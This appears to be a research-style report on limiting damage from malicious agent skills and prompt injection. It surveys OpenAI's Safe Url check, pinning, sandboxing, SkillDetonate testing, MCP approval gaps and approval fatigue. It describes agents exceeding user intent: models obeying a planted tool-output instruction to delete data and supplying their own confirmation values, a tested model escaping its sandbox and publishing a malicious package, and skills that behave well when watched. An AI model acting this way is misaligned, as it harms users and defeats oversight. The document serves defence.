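Researchers could test whether a judge relies on style by starting with malicious and harmless skills whose behaviour they have confirmed by running them. They would rewrite each skill in different tones without changing its instructions or code, then check that it still behaves the same way. In half of the trials, the judge would also receive the registry's record of the publisher. If its verdicts change with the tone, it is using style as evidence. If the publisher's record removes that effect, registries could fix much of the problem by supplying the record with every file.

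## Limiting what a deceived agent can do: OpenAI's 2026 design and other safeguards

Better judges would catch more malicious configurations, but some would still get through. Other safeguards limit what an agent can do after a malicious text has deceived it.

OpenAI argued for this approach in March 2026 in *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection*. It said the most effective real attacks now resemble social engineering, the manipulation that fraudsters use on people, more than blunt commands to a model. In 2025, outside researchers reported an attack on ChatGPT that was written as a routine office email about a company reorganisation. It worked half the time in testing.

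A common defence is a filter that sorts incoming text into attacks and ordinary content. OpenAI argues that such filters usually miss fully developed attacks, because detecting one amounts to detecting a lie, often without the necessary context. Suppose someone emails an agent asking it to send an employee's details to a compliance system. To classify the request correctly, a filter would need reliable information about whether the company has such a system and who runs it, which the email itself can't provide.

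This fits the limit on judging by text alone, but filters are still worth using, since SkillScreen found most of the attacks in its tests. OpenAI argues that a company shouldn't depend on recognising every attack, but it still relies on the model's own judgement and reports that most of the attacks it knows of fail because ChatGPT refuses to carry them out.

### The customer-service comparison

OpenAI compares an AI agent to a customer-service worker who can give refunds and gift cards. Some customers lie about a missing refund, and some make threats. The employer gives the worker rules but expects someone to fool the worker eventually. The payment system therefore limits how much the worker can refund, and other software flags probable phishing emails. If a customer's story is false but convincing, the company loses no more than the limit.

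The refund limit works because it applies no matter how convincing the story is. OpenAI recommends asking what controls a human worker would need in the same position and giving the agent the same ones.

The comparison is weaker in two respects. First, a liar usually deceives one worker at a time, whereas a popular skill delivers the same text to thousands of agents. A $50 limit per agent would still allow a loss of $500,000 across 10,000 agents, so a company also needs limits on the total. Second, a company can't cap some losses by amount, such as the theft of a password, because an attacker needs only one copy.

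### Sources and sinks

OpenAI combines this comparison with source-sink analysis, an older method from software security. A source is a way for an attacker to influence the system, such as a web page that the agent reads. A sink is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context, such as sending information to a third party, following a link or using a tool. An attack needs both, so a defender can stop it by blocking either one.

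With agent configurations, the source is hard to control. A user installs a skill so that the agent will follow it, and can't remove the influence of the skill's author without removing the skill. The remaining option is to restrict the sinks, the actions through which a deceived agent could do harm. If the agent can't send data anywhere, a deceptive skill can't make it leak a password, although it could still make the agent delete files or produce a false answer.

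### How Safe Url checks a link

Safe Url is OpenAI's control on one particular sink. When an agent opens a web address, the site's owner receives the whole address, including any private information that someone has persuaded the agent to put in it. The user may not notice, because the agent can load a page or an image in the background. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes the check:

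1. A crawler, like the ones that search engines use, builds an index of public web addresses. It has no access to users' conversations or accounts.
2. When an agent is about to open an address automatically, the software looks for that exact address in the index.
3. If the address is there, the agent opens it.
4. If not, the software either tells the agent to try another site or warns the user that the link may contain information from the conversation.

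For example, the address of a public weather page for Paris is probably in the index, so the agent can open it without asking. An address that ends with the user's email address almost certainly isn't, because the crawler never had that information. The software doesn't have to determine the agent's reason for opening either one.

OpenAI considered a list of trusted sites instead, but many trusted sites redirect visitors elsewhere, so a link can start at a reputable address and end at an attacker's. A strict list would also cause frequent warnings, which train people to click through without thinking.

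Safe Url is meant only to prevent quiet leaks through the web address itself, and OpenAI says that a page which passes may still be misleading or contain harmful instructions. Safe Url also wouldn't stop a skill's script from making its own connection, unless the script's traffic went through a similar check. Neither of OpenAI's articles includes figures for how many leaks Safe Url stops or how often it interrupts harmless browsing.

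### Safeguards that don't depend on the wording

Several older safeguards also work the same way however convincing a file is, though each answers only a limited question.

Installing only from known publishers identifies who is responsible for a skill, but the publisher may be dishonest, as xz Utils showed, or may have lost control of their account. The security company AIR reports in *Plugin4Shell* that outsiders hijacked 925 skills already in use by taking over the repositories behind them. AIR sells a managed marketplace and counted these skills itself, but the risk doesn't depend on the exact number.

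Pinning means installing one exact, reviewed version and refusing any other. Agent plugin marketplaces do this with a commit hash, a 40-character string that identifies one snapshot of the code. Users who had pinned one of the first 15 versions of `postmark-mcp` would not have received the line that copied their emails. But pinning can't show that the reviewed version was safe, and it covers only the files in the package. The Hacker News reports that in June 2026 AIR got a skill approved that relied on outside content, which could change after the review.

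Pinning also works only if the agent enforces it. In September 2026, AIR disclosed that Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI requested the pinned version of a plugin but didn't verify that they had received it. Constantin (2026) reported in *Plugin4Shell* that Anthropic and OpenAI had fixed their agents, Microsoft had not yet fixed Copilot, and Google would retire Gemini CLI without a fix. Marketplaces couldn't fully solve the problem, because the plugin has to be compared with the pinned version on the user's computer. The same kind of comparison exposed the Linux backdoor in 2003.

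Least privilege means giving a program only the access its task requires. A skill that summarises sales figures should be able to read the sales database but not change it. This limits the damage, as long as software outside the model enforces the restriction. Least privilege can't prevent misuse of access that the task needs, as in Microsoft's invoice scenario.

People also tend to give agents more access than the agents need. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026 about half the active users of its command-line coding agent had written a rule allowing some commands to run without approval. Many of these rules let the agent run any code in a language such as Python, which in practice is nearly the same as allowing every command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks off.

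Isolation means running the agent in a container or other sandbox, separate from the rest of the computer. Any damage should stay inside the sandbox, so the protection depends on what the user has put there and how the sandbox is set up. *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) describes a security test at Anthropic in which the isolation failed and a model reached the real internet. The model believed it was in a simulation and published a malicious package, which ran on 15 real systems before the registry removed it.

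Controls on outgoing data limit where a program can send information, usually through a list of approved destinations. They can stop a theft even after the agent has read a secret and tried to send it. But they don't prevent misuse of an approved destination. If a company allows its agent to email customers, a list of approved services won't stop the agent from sending one customer another's records.

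### Running a skill before installing it

These controls limit damage but don't detect whether a skill is malicious. In *Cloak and Detonate*, Ji, Xu and colleagues (2026) tried to detect malicious skills by running each one in a sandbox before installation. Their program, SkillDetonate, has an agent carry out the skill's instructions and records the system calls. King and colleagues used the same kind of evidence to classify finished sessions.

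If anything in the sandbox tries to read a sensitive file, such as a login key, SkillDetonate supplies a marker in place of the contents. It then follows the marker through other files, other programs and the model's own context. It reports the skill if marked data goes to a destination outside an approved list, if the skill writes outside its permitted folders, or if it installs or runs a program from an untrusted source.

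The markers matter because many legitimate skills read a sensitive file or use the network. When Ji and colleagues turned off the tracking, SkillDetonate found nearly as many attacks, but its false-positive rate rose from 2% to 16%.

They compared it with Cisco's scanner and with an AI judge, which was the same agent simply asked whether each skill was malicious. These results are for skills in their original form.

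| Detector | Benchmark attacks found | Real malicious skills found | Harmless skills flagged | Time per skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SkillDetonate | 98.0% | 87.6% | 2% | 153 seconds |
| AI judge | 55.3% | 84.1% | 0% | 38 seconds |
| Cisco's scanner | 64.0% | 98.6% | 2% | 21 seconds |

Cisco's scanner did best on the real skills, probably because many of them repeat the same known tricks. But when Ji and colleagues changed how malicious skills looked without changing what they did, most got past existing scanners, while SkillDetonate's results barely changed. Across the original and altered versions, SkillDetonate found an average of 97% of the benchmark attacks, with a 2% false-positive rate, and 87% of the real malicious skills.

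The 2% comes from three false alarms in 150 tests, so the true rate could plausibly be close to 6%. The 87% leaves out 81 of the 703 real skills in Guo's collection because Ji and colleagues couldn't reproduce their effects in a single Linux sandbox. If those 81 counted as misses, the figure would be about 77%.

Most of the misses happened because the test agent read the malicious instruction but didn't carry it out, which left no harmful behaviour to record. A more obedient agent might have followed the same instruction, so a clean result means only that one agent did nothing forbidden in one run. Other missed skills needed an account or an online service that the sandbox didn't have, and a few ran past the 15-minute limit. Ji and colleagues also accept that a skill could behave well whenever it appears to be under test.

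In the earlier example of 10,000 new skills with 30 malicious ones, SkillDetonate would find about 26 of the malicious skills and wrongly flag about 200 harmless ones, so roughly one alarm in nine would be real. A small team could review that many alarms. The runs would take about 18 days on one machine, or one day on 18 machines. The estimate assumes, perhaps optimistically, that ordinary harmless skills behave like the ones in the benchmark.

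### When the server and the application both leave it to the other

A person may still be able to refuse a harmful action that gets past the other controls. The MCP specification recommends that someone always be able to deny a tool call, but it doesn't specify which program must request approval. The application that runs the agent can show a prompt before making the call. The server can also request approval through a feature called elicitation, which sends the application a question to show the user.

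*When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang et al., 2026) describes a database server in the official MCP registry with a tool that deletes a whole database. The server asks the user to confirm, but it deletes the database anyway if the application can't pass the question on. By default, 26 of the 41 applications and developer toolkits in the study, including Cline and LibreChat, neither pass on such questions nor show a prompt of their own, so their users would lose the database without being asked. The developers of another server, for mapping software, turned off its confirmation by default because they expected applications to handle it.

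To see how common such gaps are, Yao and colleagues examined the code in 1,000 server repositories and in the 41 applications and toolkits, all popular open-source projects. They counted a tool as destructive if it could do something hard to undo, such as deleting data, sending a message or moving money.

- An estimated 90% of destructive tools have no confirmation step on the server.
- By default, 32 of the 41 applications and toolkits have no approval step, including 16 of the 25 applications.
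- When Yao and colleagues paired each destructive tool in their sample with each of the 25 applications, nobody had to approve the action in 60.7% of the pairs.

Adding seven closed-source applications, including Claude Code and Cursor, lowered the last figure to 47.5%. These figures are shares of possible combinations and count popular and obscure applications equally, so they don't show how often real users go unprotected.

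Yao and colleagues also tested whether models would take advantage of the gap. They planted an instruction in a tool's output telling the model to delete an extra note, and ran five inexpensive models through four toolkits. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash never deleted the extra note, but the other four models did so in 479 of 960 runs. Some runs used a server that required a confirmation value, which protects the user only if it comes from outside the model, but the model could supply the value itself and often did.

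The study assumes that the server is honest. A server can label a tool as read-only or destructive, but a dishonest developer can falsify a label as easily as a description. The specification therefore requires applications to distrust labels unless they come from a trusted server.

### How people respond to approval prompts

Even when a prompt appears, the user may not read it. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission requests. Most requests are for safe, routine commands, so this rate doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic also commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who thought they were taking part in a coding study. Once in each session, the software replaced the text of a permission request with a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

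The testers were working in a test environment, not on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful. But the commands were clearly dangerous, and people would presumably miss more of them if they looked routine.

This decline in attention is called approval fatigue. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, reports that repeated approvals may reflect habit, tiredness or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust in the agent. A company could therefore be wrong to treat a long run of approvals as proof that an agent is reliable.

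Approval prompts also often lack the information a careful user would need. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging users' files, and user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt was uninformative, typically because it showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, a user who approves a routine-looking request to run a set-up script approves everything in the script.

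One alternative is to have people set rules in advance. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people who weren't programmers. Each supervised a simulated day in which an agent took 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something.

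Participants with standing rules blocked about 20 percentage points fewer of the unwanted actions than those who decided on each action individually. They had chosen "ask" rather than "allow" or "never" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions later. They personally approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead in their group.

Anthropic's auto mode replaces most approval prompts with an AI judge. The judge blocked 89% of the commands in the testers' experiment and missed 116. The human testers had refused only six of those 116, so also requiring an ordinary user's approval would have helped very little.

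Auto mode differs from the judges that read skills because malicious text can't influence its judge directly, however normal the text looks. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the judge receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the text that tools return. If a file leads the agent to try to send passwords to a stranger, the judge doesn't read the file and only has to decide whether the user asked for passwords to go to that address.

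The judge still makes mistakes. In an earlier test, it missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the judge had identified the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to important systems.

### One harmless skill

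Suppose a developer installs a skill called `release-notes`. Its instructions tell the agent to run a bundled script that lists recent changes to a program, write a summary, and post it to the team's chat channel. It is an ordinary skill, with the parts *SkillGate* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes as typical. Without restrictions, the skill would run with all of the developer's access.

| Check | Result | What remains unknown |
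|---|---|---|
| Publisher | One person, with a two-year-old account | Whether they are honest and still control it |
| Pinned version | The files match the reviewed copy | Whether the reviewer missed something |
| Least privilege | The skill can read the project, write one file and post in one channel | Whether it will misuse that access |
| Isolation | It runs in a container with only a copy of the project | Whether it will damage that copy |
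| Outgoing data | It can connect only to the chat service | What it will post there |
| Trial run | Nothing forbidden happens, but posting fails because the sandbox has no chat account | What the skill does after posting |
| Approval prompt | The developer allows the script to run | What the script does, since the prompt shows only its name |

These results don't prove that the skill is harmless, because a malicious skill with the same instructions could get the same results in every row. But it could do much less damage than before. It might post something false or confidential in the team's channel, or spoil a copy of the project. It couldn't read the login keys in the developer's home folder, because the container doesn't include them, and it couldn't send the code to a stranger.

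The honest skill also becomes harder to use. If the script looks up bug reports on another site, it will fail until the developer adds that site to the list. If the developer asked the agent only to write the notes, a judge like the one in auto mode might block the agent from posting them, because the instruction to post came from the skill and not from the developer. The developer might welcome a chance to read the notes first, but the block is another interruption.

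### What the safeguards cost

Yao and colleagues calculated that if every application asked for approval unless a tool was labelled as safe, the share of pairs with no approval would fall from 60.7% to 5.4%. But users would also have to approve many more harmless actions. Among tools that looked destructive but weren't, the share of pairs with a prompt would rise from 32.5% to 82.6%. Some of the added protection would probably be lost because of how people respond to repeated prompts.

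If servers instead refused to act whenever they couldn't request the user's approval, no destructive action would run without approval, but 71% of the pairs would end in a refusal. In some of those cases, the user would have already approved the action in the application, but the server can't detect that approval.

Isolation also takes work to maintain. Anthropic notes that each new capability needs its own configuration, and that anything requiring access to the network or the host computer breaks the isolation. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) points out that letting an agent act freely in a sandbox is safe only if someone has configured the sandbox correctly. A developer who finds this work tiresome can usually switch the sandbox off.

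Companies can spare employees many of these decisions by having someone else choose the tools. GitHub's *Agent Plugins 1.0 in VS Code, Copilot CLI, and the Copilot app* (2026) describes an open standard, published in August, that packages skills and MCP servers together for use with different agents. In November, GitHub added a setting that lets administrators require Copilot's skills and servers to come through plugins, according to KBY Technologies' *GitHub Copilot Plugin-Only Setting and Agent 365 Audit Streaming*.

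An administrator who keeps an approved list can run checks that are impractical for an individual, such as a trial run of every new version. But everyone else depends on the judgement of that administrator, who may also approve a malicious skill that reads like a normal one. The skill would then reach the whole company with an official endorsement. Useful skills from unknown authors may also never get onto the list, because nobody has time to review them.

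A curator can at least withdraw a bad skill for everyone once someone reports it. That helps existing users only if the withdrawal also removes the copies on their computers, which didn't happen with the skills Zenity reported.
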